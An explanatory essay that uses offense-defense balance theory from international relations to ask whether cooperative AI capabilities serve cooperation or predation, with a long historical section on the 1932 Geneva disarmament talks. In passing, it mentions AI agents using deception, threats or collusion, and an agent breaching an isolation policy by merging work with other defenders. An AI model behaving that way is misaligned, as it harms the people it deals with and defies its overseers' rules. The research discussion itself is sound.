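# Offense-defense balance theory as a model for rating AI cooperative capabilities

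## The question and the ideas it joins

Offense-defense balance theory in international relations concerns whether the military means of a given period make it easier to attack or to defend. Researchers who study how AI systems interact with one another and with people similarly ask whether a skill such as understanding others, communicating or making commitments is more useful to agents that seek mutual benefit or to agents that seek to deceive, threaten or exploit.

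The ability to make a binding commitment illustrates the problem. Two states may both want an arms treaty and still refuse to sign because each expects the other to cheat. If both can bind themselves to comply, the treaty becomes possible. Suppose instead that a strong state demands a province from its neighbor. The neighbor may refuse because it doubts that anyone would fight a destructive war over one province. If the strong state can bind itself to fight, the doubt disappears and the neighbor may give in. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that giving up some of one's options can be an advantage, provided that the other side believes the commitment will hold, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes in a review of commitment devices.

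Two games from the research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrate the contrast with numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the other with -0.5. Defecting gives a player half a point more whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. If one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so both cooperate. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does; if only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If one driver is visibly unable to turn the wheel, the other gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by going straight, and so swerves. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* presents this commitment as a way to avert a crash. It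 does avert one, but compared with both drivers swerving, the committed driver gains half a point and the other loses half a point.

Can we rate a capability by which of its uses it helps more? Scholars of war have argued over this kind of rating for decades.

### The security dilemma

Offense-defense theory starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one party takes to be safer make others less safe. The standard account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. A later study, *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, ranks it among the most important works on international relations in recent decades. Jervis begins from the fact that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. Unlike a householder's window bars, which alarm only burglars, the forces a state builds for its own protection often alarm its neighbors,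 because those forces could also attack them.

Jervis gives the example of Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade or isolate its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this argument half correct. The German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but the Germans knew that in any quarrel their own colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British Navy, whatever the British intended.

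The reasoning that drives such rivalries is easy to follow from one rival's point of view. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money without changing their relative positions. The memorandum therefore favored building, and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

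Not every conflict has this structure. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, and that their policy, which would have suited such a leader, proved disastrous against him. A party that wants safety may buy similar weapons to one that wants conquest, so outsiders have to judge which kind they are facing.

Offense-defense theorists claim that two conditions determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending against that attack, for a given objective, form of conflict and set of actors (scholars disagree about how to measure it). Where defense is easier, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbors only slightly less safe, and states that are content with what they have can all be fairly safe at once. Where attack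 is easier, even contented states have reason to strike first. The second condition is distinguishability, which is whether observers can tell the means of attack from the means of defense. If they can, a state can acquire protection without also acquiring the power to invade, although governments had serious difficulty when they tried to sort weapons this way at a disarmament conference in 1932. Both conditions depend on geography as well as technology. They can also change over time, while the absence of a world government does not, so they offer an explanation of why some periods are more dangerous than others.

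### Cooperative AI and its four groups of capabilities

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish it from AI alignment, the effort to make a system's goals match what the human in charge of it intends. Alignment is a "vertical" problem, between a principal and the agent that serves it. Cooperative AI takes the parties' goals as given and deals with the "horizontal" problem between two or more principals whose goals differ. It mainly deals with mixed motives, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The parties have nothing to cooperate about only when one side's gain is always the other's loss, and Dafoe and colleagues think such situations are rare outside board games and the research built on them.

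A cooperative capability is an ability that helps an agent reach outcomes that benefit everyone involved. Dafoe and colleagues sort these abilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate all four with self-driving cars. Understanding means adequately considering the consequences of one's actions, what others will do, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behavior. A car needs it to judge whether a fast-walking pedestrian with a phone has noticed the traffic. Communication means sharing information, as when a car warns those behind it of debris on the road. It requires some common ground between sender and receiver and, where their interests conflict, a way for the sender to be believed when the receiver has good reason to suspect a lie.

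Commitment addresses cases where cooperation fails even though everyone is well informed. A driver in heavy traffic might make room for another car to cross several lanes, but only if that car is committed to moving on rather than staying in the gap. People solve such problems with reputations, contracts and trusted third parties, and engineers can add tamper-resistant hardware and self-executing contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a software implementation in which AI agents built on language models negotiate contracts among themselves, in forms ranging from formal to everyday language. In its bargaining test, self-interested agents performed poorly when the parties' positions were unequal.

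Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules that structure behavior. For drivers, they include the rule about which side of the road to use, and could include a congestion charge that AI helps to design. The word "capability" fits only loosely here, because a congestion charge is a feature of a whole population of drivers rather than a skill of any single car. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their list consists mostly of agents' cognitive skills but also includes properties of hardware and what institutions can do.

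### Coercion, predatory use and dual-use skills

In a chapter on what could go wrong, the same paper defines coercion as an actor's efforts to "get something from another through threats or the use of force", and observes that each of the individual skills also serves coercion. Understanding a target includes understanding its weaknesses. An agent that can send messages others take as honest has a skill needed for lying, and a credible commitment can back a threat as well as a promise.

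Coercion in this sense is both too narrow and too broad to define what a rating should count as harm. It is too narrow because it covers threats and force, while many of the worrying uses involve deceit. (Dafoe and colleagues give deception as an example of a coercive capability, though their definition does not quite allow it.) It is too broad because some coercion supports cooperation. A legal contract, for example, is worth signing because the parties accept punishment if they break it. The more useful category is predatory use, which means using a capability to gain at another's expense by deception, threat or exploitation. This category includes swindles but excludes agreed penalties for breach of contract.

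Collusion is a further harm that neither term captures well. Firms that fix prices cooperate successfully with one another at their customers' expense. According to *Back-fire Risks*, a unit in the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, no clear-cut technical distinction separates cooperation from collusion. Whether a use counts as cooperative therefore depends on who is included among the parties.

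The course unit calls skills of this kind dual-use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. The term dates from the Cold War, when export-control officials applied it to goods with both civilian and military uses. Theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and feel, helps an agent both cooperate and manipulate. The ability to punish upholds social norms but also makes extortion possible. According to the unit, essentially every capability that gives influence over others is dual-use. If that is right, skills can't simply be divided into good and bad, but they may still differ in degree. The question is then whether some capabilities are cooperation-biased, meaning more useful for mutually beneficial cooperation than for coercion or other predatory use.

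### Capability and propensity

A capability rating has to separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate. Such a system is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, though not for lack of skill. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* includes vengefulness and spite in the example propensities it lists for grant applicants.

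Capabilities and propensities are also modeled differently. In the standard model that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from, a system with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness, so more capability always helps. For a propensity θ, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), with a scaling factor, so that success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system picks the last and a timid one the first, so both miss the option with the highest expected value even if their arithmetic is perfect.

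An AI agent can cooperate too little or too much. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes an agent that handles security incidents. The agent can fail by refusing to share data with other defenders, or by merging its work with theirs when an isolation policy forbids it.

Experiments suggest that a model able to cooperate may not tend to do so. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models played public goods games, in which each player's contribution produces rewards that the whole group shares equally. Models trained to reason at length cooperated less than conventional ones. The experimenters had given them no cooperative goal, so the result is evidence about their inclination to cooperate but little evidence about their ability. *CoopEval* (2026) placed six language models in four social dilemmas, each modified by one of four families of mechanisms for sustaining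 cooperation. Contracts and mediation were especially effective among capable models, according to the summary in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026). A strong model may therefore free-ride in one setting and keep a bargain in another, so a cooperation score from either setting alone would be a poor guide to its skills.

Jervis's argument about states suggests a reason not to judge an AI system by its propensity alone, even if it is well disposed now. He writes that leaders who support the status quo cannot bind their successors, and that minds and values change while the weapons remain. A skill built into an AI system may likewise end up serving a different user, or a retrained version of the system with different inclinations.

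### Differential technology development

The people who want ratings are those who have to choose what to build or fund. Differential technology development means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed this idea into an approach to governing innovation in *Differential technology development* (2022). *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, their post announcing the paper, credits the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The technologies they would advance include defensive ones, which lower the risk from another technology without altering it, and substitutes, which deliver similar benefits with less danger.

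The usual illustration, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's course also uses, is seat belts and fast cars. The number of people who die on the roads depends partly on which arrives first and how soon drivers adopt belts. Adoption can take a long time. Volvo patented the three-point belt in 1958 and made it standard in one of its cars the following year, according to Volvo Group's *Life saver for 60 years*. Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and required people to wear them from 1976. However, the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* reports that the wearing rate rose from around 60 to over 90 percent only after fines began in August 1984.

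Sandbrink and colleagues say that the approach requires the ability to anticipate a technology's impacts and to influence its timing, and they judge both to be sometimes feasible. The impacts of seat belts are fairly easy to anticipate, at least once car crashes have begun to occur, because a belt is of little use to anyone who wants to cause an accident. The impacts of commitment devices are much harder to anticipate. Someone who chooses to advance them has to predict whether they will mostly help people make treaties or make threats, and a wrong prediction would speed up the risk that the policy was meant to reduce.

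Funders already face this choice. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million philanthropic commitment, wants to favor progress on capabilities that raise social welfare across a wide range of environments over progress on those that also serve deception or manipulation. Under *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, one of its two high-priority areas for 2025 grants, it invites research on whether particular capabilities should be expected to help or harm cooperation overall, or only in specific settings. It has also funded a project at Uppsala University to measure the coercive capabilities of AI systems. According to the grant description, some of these capabilities are also essential for cooperation. In its course, the foundation advises researchers to weigh the risks each time they choose a direction or decide to publish, and to ask safety-minded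 colleagues when in doubt.

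## What the offense-defense balance measures and predicts

Anyone who wants to favor capabilities that mostly help cooperation needs to measure how much a capability helps each kind of use. Scholars of war have proposed several such measures for military technology, most of which start from Jervis's definition. He says offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. "Easier" could mean several things, and Jervis separates two questions within it.

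### Spending and striking first

One question is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each additional dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The answer mainly affects arms races. Suppose 50 cents is enough. If one state adds $100 million to its forces, its neighbor can offset this with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the race ends after the two have added about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, the same first step leads to a response of $200 million, then $400 million, and neither state reaches a point where it can stop. These figures are invented, but they follow Jervis's reasoning that states can probably avoid an arms race when defense has the advantage, as long as they don't demand an unreasonable degree of safety.

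The other question is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to attack or to wait. This matters most in a crisis. Bombers that an enemy could destroy on their airfields are useful only if they take off in time, and the enemy's bombers may be in the same position. Each government then has to consider that the other may strike because it fears being struck. Jervis compares this to a police officer in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. Bombers that are vulnerable only in flight do not create this pressure to strike first.

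The two answers often go together. If a dollar of offense overcomes a dollar of defense and the budgets are equal, both states will probably build forces for attack and prefer to strike first.

### Jervis's four worlds

The other condition in Jervis's theory is distinguishability, meaning whether the means of attack visibly differ from the means of defense. When they do, the security dilemma nearly disappears, whereas a defensive advantage only eases it. States that are content with what they have can then recognize one another, get warning of an attack because an aggressor has to build offensive forces first, and agree to ban the weapons that make invasion possible. Combining the two conditions gives four possible worlds.

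| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: contented states arm and behave like aggressors | The security dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible policies |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

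Jervis thinks that most periods of history come closest to the top right. Attacking was usually harder than defending, but fortifications usually came with armies and mobile guns that could also support an invasion. His example for the bottom row is nuclear missiles on submarines. These missiles are not the main means of destroying the other side's submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. If the submarines are also hard to find, the result is the doubly stable world. If antisubmarine weapons work very well, offense gains the advantage, but a peaceful state can still show its intentions by not buying them.

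Jervis places Europe before the First World War close to the doubly dangerous world, since its leaders believed that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures. He also writes that the first decade of the twentieth century would have been doubly stable if those leaders had understood the technology available to them. Germany could have protected itself on both sides with strong defenses, and nobody would have gained by moving first in a crisis. That claim is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere in the article that, for most of the period between 1871 and 1914, no one could have distinguished the forces best suited to holding territory from those best suited to taking it. He is consistent in holding that the leaders misjudged the offense-defense balance and acted on that misjudgment.

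Some scholars doubt that a visible difference between offensive and defensive forces would reveal much about a state's intentions. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) explains that defensive realists think it may be possible to infer a state's intentions from the forces it chooses. Offensive realists consider this hopeless because aggressors have reason to hide what they want. Jervis would answer that a state can't invade with forces that can't cross a border, whatever it wants. That answer works only where such forces exist and are enough to protect the state.

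### Rival definitions

Later scholars disagreed about what the balance is. Jack Levy's 1984 survey, *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*, collects definitions that include the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, and the incentive to strike first. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the balance as a ratio of costs and treat the advantage of striking first as a separate concept.

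Other definitions concern the outcome of an attack. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera gives one possible measure, the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. In his earlier dissertation, he asked what proportion of the territory of states at war is likely to change hands. Fearon (1997), in a draft titled *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, instead compares state i's expected utility from attacking a rival, Aᵢ, with its expected utility from defending against an attack by that rival, Dᵢ. Anything that raises Aᵢ − Dᵢ shifts the balance toward offense. A wide stretch of water between the two states lowers the difference and so favors defense. The measure gives only the direction of a change. An invention could also, in principle, favor offense for one state and defense for another.

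These definitions can give different results for the same invention. For example, two evenly matched states might fight wars that nearly always end in stalemate, with a few border villages changing hands. Suppose a new weapon then makes every war end in total victory for one side, with the attacker and defender equally likely to win. The proportion of territory that changes hands rises from almost none to all of the loser's territory, which suggests that offense now dominates. Fearon's difference does not change, because attacking is still worth as much as defending.

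Fearon raises this possibility as a weakness in the method he recommends for studying history. He thinks it is virtually impossible to work out a period's overall balance by adding up the effects of its weapons and doctrines, so he proposes looking at its wars instead. Long wars of attrition with few decisive battles indicate that defense dominated, while short wars with large transfers of territory indicate that offense did. This method avoids the disputes over particular weapons, but anyone using it would classify the weapon in the example as offensive.

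### The cost ratio and its assumptions

Glaser and Kaufmann define the offense-defense balance as the cost of the cheapest force that an attacker could use to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A ratio of 3 means the attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender, and a higher ratio means a greater advantage for defense.

Some theorists make the offense-defense balance measurable by applying it to a particular pair of states rather than to a whole era. Analysts then don't have to decide whether a tank is an offensive weapon. They estimate what force one state would need to defeat the other, given their weapons and the ground between them, which military planners already study as net assessment. However, this approach loses some of the theory's original purpose. As Fearon points out, variation in a system-wide balance was supposed to explain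 why some periods had more wars than others, and a set of ratios for individual pairs of states does not obviously explain that.

The most important assumption is that each side chooses the best forces and strategy available to it. Without it, the ratio would reflect commanders' mistakes as well as what the technology allows. For example, nuclear weapons favor defense if both sides keep them where they can survive an attack and strike back. A state that crowds its bombers onto exposed airfields gives its rival an incentive to attack, but that incentive comes from the deployment, not the weapons.

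Assuming optimal play can also change how we interpret Germany's success with tanks. Fearon notes that, in the conventional view, tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, although few military leaders outside Germany realized it. Yet defense is usually thought to have dominated the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s, where both sides had many tanks. If every army in the 1930s had used tanks as well as possible, defense might have dominated then too. Germany's lead in using them would count as a change in the balance of power, since it helped one state rather than attackers in general.

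Glaser and Kaufmann keep the balance separate from power, meaning a state's resources compared with its rival's, and from military skill. Suppose the ratio is 3, so an attacker must spend 30 to take territory from a defender who spends 10. An attacker rich enough to spend 40 can take the territory even though defense has the advantage. An incompetent attacker may fail after spending 30, but that would be no reason to revise the ratio.

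The optimality assumption is useful for judging what a technology makes possible, but less useful for predicting what governments will do. In 1914, a ratio that assumed optimal play would have favored defense, so anyone who used it to predict behavior would have expected caution. Fearon concludes that whether to assume optimal play should depend on the analyst's purpose, and that predicting behavior requires looking at the doctrines states actually have.

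A recent application to Taiwan shows how much can depend on whether we assume optimal play. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda assess drones with four indicators drawn from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment. They argue that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defense against China by increasing the attacker's losses, complicating its logistics and making it less certain how a war would go. To gain this advantage, Taiwan would have to buy drones at reasonable cost, keep producing them under pressure and adapt its military doctrine. A ratio that assumed optimal play would take the new doctrine for granted, although Taiwan may not adopt it.

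### Contest success functions

Treating the balance as a single ratio also assumes that it stays the same at every level of spending. Sean Lynn-Jones, in a 1995 definition, gives the example of a state that must invest $3 million to defeat one that has invested $1 million, a balance of 3:1. If that ratio is constant, $6 million must be just enough to defeat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that nothing guarantees this. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid the problem by tying their ratio to what the defender has actually spent, which makes the balance a function of that spending rather than a constant, though they do not draw attention to this. Both definitions also assume that an attack either succeeds or fails and that spending determines which, but a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure might succeed only partly, and its success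 might be a matter of probability.

Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the single number with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success from what the attacker and the defender each invest. If A is the attacker's investment, D the defender's and S a measure of success, then

E[S] = F(A, D).

S might be the area of land captured, its economic value, or 1 for victory and 0 for defeat. Investment can be measured in money, in military units adjusted for quality, or in utility, meaning how much the spending hurts the state that does it. Utility is often what matters for strategy, but money is easier to measure.

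They then derive two metrics from F. The ratio-for-success takes a target level of success S\* and compares the defender's investment with the smallest investment that would let the attacker expect to reach it:

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}.

The success-from-a-ratio works in the opposite direction. It takes a fixed ratio R\* of the defender's investment to the attacker's, so that A = D/R\*, and gives the success the attacker can then expect:

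F(D/R\*, D).

For example, suppose an attacker wants an even chance of victory. The attacker needs to spend 30 when the defender spends 10. If the defender later raises its spending to 20, the attacker needs 80. One function that fits these figures is F(A, D) = A / (A + 2D + 0.1D²), where F is the attacker's probability of victory, A is the attacker's spending and D is the defender's.

| Defender spends | Attacker needs | 1998 cost ratio | 2019 ratio-for-success | Attacker's chance if it spends three times as much as the defender |
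|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30/10 = 3 | 10/30 = 1/3 | 50% |
| 20 | 80 | 80/20 = 4 | 20/80 = 1/4 | 43% |

Every column shows that attacking has become harder, but the two ratios move in opposite directions. Glaser and Kaufmann put the attacker's cost in the numerator, so a higher number means the balance favors defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe inverted the ratio so that a higher number means the balance favors offense, which they thought more intuitive. Anyone who compares figures from the two papers without noticing this will get the conclusion backward.

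The exact chances in the last column depend on the function chosen for the example, but whether they are above or below one half does not, as long as more spending always improves the attacker's chance. In the second row, an attacker that spends three times as much as the defender spends 60. It needs 80 for an even chance, so its chance must be below one half.

If the function had been F(A, D) = A / (A + 3D), doubling both sides' spending would have changed nothing. The attacker would need 30 against 10 and 60 against 20, as in Lynn-Jones's example. Any function that depends only on the ratio of A to D gives the same metrics at every level of spending, so a single number is enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that simple models of invasions and cyberattacks do not depend only on this ratio, and that rising investment on both sides can favor offense first and defense later. Their metrics describe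 only how effective the two sides' investments are. Like Glaser and Kaufmann, Garfinkel and Dafoe leave out Jervis's question about who gains by striking first.

### What offensive advantage is supposed to cause

Jervis expects an offensive advantage to cause arms races and preemptive attacks, and to change how states behave long before a crisis. If leaders expect wars to be short, they keep large forces ready and react quickly to a rival's purchases, because weapons ordered after the fighting starts will arrive too late. They also look for allies in peacetime, which tends to divide states into two camps. If they expect wars to be frequent as well, they are quicker to interpret an ambiguous move as hostile. An offensive advantage also makes war more attractive, because the winner can expect large gains and small losses.

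He illustrates this with the two world wars. Bismarck's victories had been quick and decisive, with fairly small losses, and European leaders assumed that the next war would go the same way. They formed semipermanent alliances, spent heavily on arms and, when war seemed likely in 1914, felt strong pressure to attack first. Naval commanders knew that submarines, mines and coastal defenses protected a fleet in port, so each navy prepared to defend itself. After the trench warfare of World War I, leaders expected defense to keep its advantage. In 1939 the armies on the Western Front took up defensive positions, and Britain and France never seriously considered attacking while the German army was busy in Poland. The security dilemma was weaker, but the defensive advantage did not restrain Hitler, who looked for ways around it.

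Van Evera makes the most extensive case that the balance matters. He argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, lists ten ways an offensive advantage can cause it, and tests the claim on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789. Fearon had already objected to the evidence in Van Evera's earlier dissertation. Its measure of the balance included diplomacy, so a period when Britain actively opposed aggressors counted as defensive. Fearon argues that diplomacy accounted for nearly all of Van Evera's explanation of European history after 1815, which brings the hypothesis close to the claim that war is less likely when states act to prevent it. Fearon also objects that scholars had relied on the First World War both to generate the theory and to test it.

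### Why offensive advantage might make leaders cautious

Fearon's theoretical objection starts from the fact that war harms both sides, so two states that fight over something could usually have divided it in a way that both would prefer to fighting. He calls the set of such agreements the bargaining range, and suggests that war becomes more likely as the range narrows. The limits of the range depend on what each state expects to get by attacking, since a state can choose to attack but not to be attacked.

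An invented example shows how the usual theory can be right. Two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If each has an even chance of winning no matter who attacks, attacking is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Both prefer any division that gives each at least 40 to war, which leaves a range of 20 to bargain over. If attacking raises a state's chance of winning to 60 percent, it is worth 50 to each, and only an equal division can prevent war. At 65 percent, attacking is worth 55 to each, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

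However, the balance can also shift toward offense because defending gets worse, even if attacking gets no more rewarding. Suppose, with even chances again, that new weapons cause great destruction wherever the fighting takes place, so that the attacker loses 15 in the fighting and the defender loses 30. Attacking is now worth 35 and defending 20. The two were equal before, so by Fearon's definition the balance has shifted toward offense. But each state will now settle for 35 rather than 40, so the bargaining range has grown from 20 to 30.

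Leaders also have reason to be cautious when offense has the advantage because war becomes riskier. Where defense dominates, a ruler can fight over a border province with little fear that an enemy army will reach the capital. Offensive advantages make total victory and total defeat more likely, and Fearon argues that leaders who care about survival dislike such gambles even when they would like to expand. This aversion to risk can greatly widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose a leader's utility from holding x percent of the disputed territory is √x, ignoring the costs of fighting. A war certain to leave the territory evenly split is worth as much as a settlement of 50. A war with an even chance of winning or losing everything has an expected utility of half of √100, which is 5, the same as a settlement of only 25. Two such leaders would both accept only an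 even split in place of the first war, but any division from 25 to 75 in place of the second.

Fearon finds some support for this in European history. From 1648 to 1789, wars were frequent and on average bloodier, and they tended to be long contests of attrition, which by his method means defense dominated. Between 1815 and 1914, wars were rarer, shorter and more decisive. Mass armies had made it possible to overthrow a regime, so a state that went to war more often risked its own. Two other facts, however, favor the usual theory. Nuclear weapons have coincided with peace among the major powers, and states that are far apart, where distance helps the defender, fight far less often than neighbors.

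The historical comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. A method that infers the balance from the length and decisiveness of wars partly measures how risky war was, and Fearon argues that such risk should deter leaders. The method does not show that attacking had become more valuable relative to defending. A peaceful century also does not show that offensive advantages are harmless, because governments may have worked harder at diplomacy after seeing what Napoleon's armies could do.

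### The U-shaped effect on welfare

Knowing how the offense-defense balance affects war is not enough to know how it affects welfare, because spending on arms can also ruin states. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They find that as offensive advantage grows, welfare first falls and then rises. Welfare is highest under a large defensive advantage, because attacking is difficult and a few arms are enough to deter it. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, so welfare is lower there, though still higher than at intermediate levels.

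The curve can turn upward because arming and fighting use up resources separately. In a simplified example with invented numbers, not the paper's, two states each start with 100 units of resources. When defense is strong, each can deter an attack by spending 5 on arms, which leaves it with 95. As attacking gets easier, deterrence takes more arms. When it takes 50, the states are still at peace, but each has only 50 left.

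Now suppose that a war would destroy 60 of the two states' combined 200 and give the remaining 140 to the winner. If they are evenly matched, each can expect 70, minus what it spends on arms. While the size of the armies still largely decides who wins, each might spend 30 and expect 40, so both are better off fighting once deterrence costs each of them more than 60. If attacking becomes so easy that the outcome depends almost entirely on who strikes first, a bigger army adds little, and each might spend only 5 and expect 65. As attacking gets easier, what each state can expect falls from 95 to 50 to 40, then rises to 65 because the states no longer pay for huge armies, even though war has become unavoidable.

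Trager and his coauthors build a more general model than this, in three versions. It extends a 2018 analysis by Fearon, partly by letting states value the present relative to the future. The first version takes the level of arms as given and has the states interact only once, so the burden of arms can respond to the offense-defense balance only in the later versions.

How reassuring the upturn is depends on what counts as welfare. The calculation above assumes that the winner's gain in territory offsets the loser's loss, so it counts only destruction and arms as waste. People in the conquered state might not agree that their loss is offset. If the U-shape is right, a small shift toward defense does not always help. Where offense has a large advantage, the shift may give states a reason to build large armies again without making them strong enough to keep the peace. A measure of which side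 a technology favors would show the improvement in defense but not the resulting fall in welfare.

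## Why weapons resisted classification

A measure of the offense-defense balance describes a whole situation, including two states' budgets, the terrain between them and everything they could buy. Governments that want to make war less likely can change little of that, but they can agree to give up particular weapons. To do so, they need to know which weapons help attackers more than defenders. Jervis quotes a 1933 message in which Franklin Roosevelt told disarmament negotiators that if all nations gave up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, defenses would become impregnable and every frontier would be secure. By then the negotiators had spent a spring trying to decide which weapons those were.

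### The Geneva conference of 1932

The League of Nations' disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. In April the American delegate Hugh Gibson proposed that the conference treat the abolition of aggressive weapons as the first requirement of disarmament. The Dominion, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that he named tanks, heavy mobile guns and poison gas (*Prohibited Arms*, 1932). André Tardieu of France objected that the proposal covered only land weapons, whereas France held that armaments of all kinds depend on one another (the Dominion, *10,000-Ton Limit*, 1932). Gibson's list would have done little to weaken the United States, whose strength lay in its navy.

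Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, then put forward two resolutions in more general terms. Hansard (1932), the official record of Britain's Parliament, prints both. The first approved "qualitative disarmament", which meant choosing certain classes of weapons and banning them for all states or placing them under international control. Under the second, expert commissions had to select, from all land, sea and air armaments, the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defense, or most threatening to civilians.

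A weapon could qualify by meeting any one of these tests, which measure different things. "Specifically offensive" seems to describe the weapon itself. A weapon's effectiveness against national defense depends on what defenses a nation has. Its danger to civilians need not be related to either, since a weapon can kill many people without helping an army take ground.

The air experts found that every kind of air armament had some offensive use, though they did not rule out defensive uses. Because the finding covered all aircraft, it gave no basis for selecting some of them. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932), the commission had already rejected, by 22 votes to 7, a German motion to class all military aviation as offensive. Germany had no air force because the Treaty of Versailles had abolished it. The German delegate argued that the victors had done so because of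 its aggressive nature, which made it hard for them to claim that their own aircraft were less aggressive.

Britain, the United States and Japan had the largest battle fleets, and their experts maintained that battleships were not offensive. Other states said they were. According to *No Agreement*, a British wire report of May 27, the naval commission could only record the powers' differing views on battleships, aircraft carriers and submarines.

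The land experts had trouble even defining a tank. In a May 31 telegram to Washington, *500.A15A4 Land Armaments/91*, Gibson called their reply "verbose, indeterminate and inconclusive" and complained that it lumped tanks together with armored cars. Colonel Strong, the American on the technical committee, blamed his colleagues' political preoccupations. The powers defeated in the First World War wanted to abolish every weapon the peace treaties had taken from them. France opposed limits on any mechanized means of warfare. Britain feared for its lighter fighting vehicles and supply trucks, while Poland and Bulgaria feared losing a means of defense against a Soviet attack.

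Attempts to classify tanks by weight also failed. The British proposed to count armed and armored vehicles of over 25 tons as specifically offensive. The French replied that only tanks of about 70 tons were useful against permanent fortifications, so only those qualified. That standard would have exempted nearly every tank then in service. Gibson noted that it also seemed to contradict the usual French view that medium tanks were offensive and very heavy ones were defensive because they could not travel far.

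In July the British government told Parliament, in a statement printed in Hansard, that it wanted to abolish tanks of over 20 tons. It argued that lighter tanks had too little armor and crossed trenches too poorly to assault well-organized defenses. It added that Britain's small volunteer army needed them to make up for its lack of numbers. This second argument was about Britain's needs rather than what tanks can do.

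Gibson judged other governments' motives but did not examine his own government's in the same way. Even so, the states' technical judgments match their interests too closely to be a coincidence. On June 7 the land commission admitted that it could not agree unanimously on the offensiveness of any single land weapon (Auckland Star, *Land Armaments*, 1932).

A special committee of fourteen states had more success with poison gas, largely by avoiding the question of offensiveness. The League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932) records that most members thought gas met the first two tests, while others thought it might be equally effective in attack and defense. The committee saw no point in settling this, because everyone agreed that gas met the test of threatening civilians, and meeting one test was enough. Its members unanimously condemned flamethrowers for their cruelty,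 but only a majority found them specifically offensive. They thought germ warfare so odious that it should be banned whether or not it met any of the tests.

The conference kept pursuing the idea. In June the Americans offered a broader plan, which they said would greatly reduce offensive strength compared with defensive strength in all nations, according to the League of Nations' *Declaration of Mr. Gibson* (1932). On July 20 Britain, the United States, France and Italy agreed on the principle of limiting land artillery, according to another wire report, *Disarmament*. But Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks produced no disarmament treaty.

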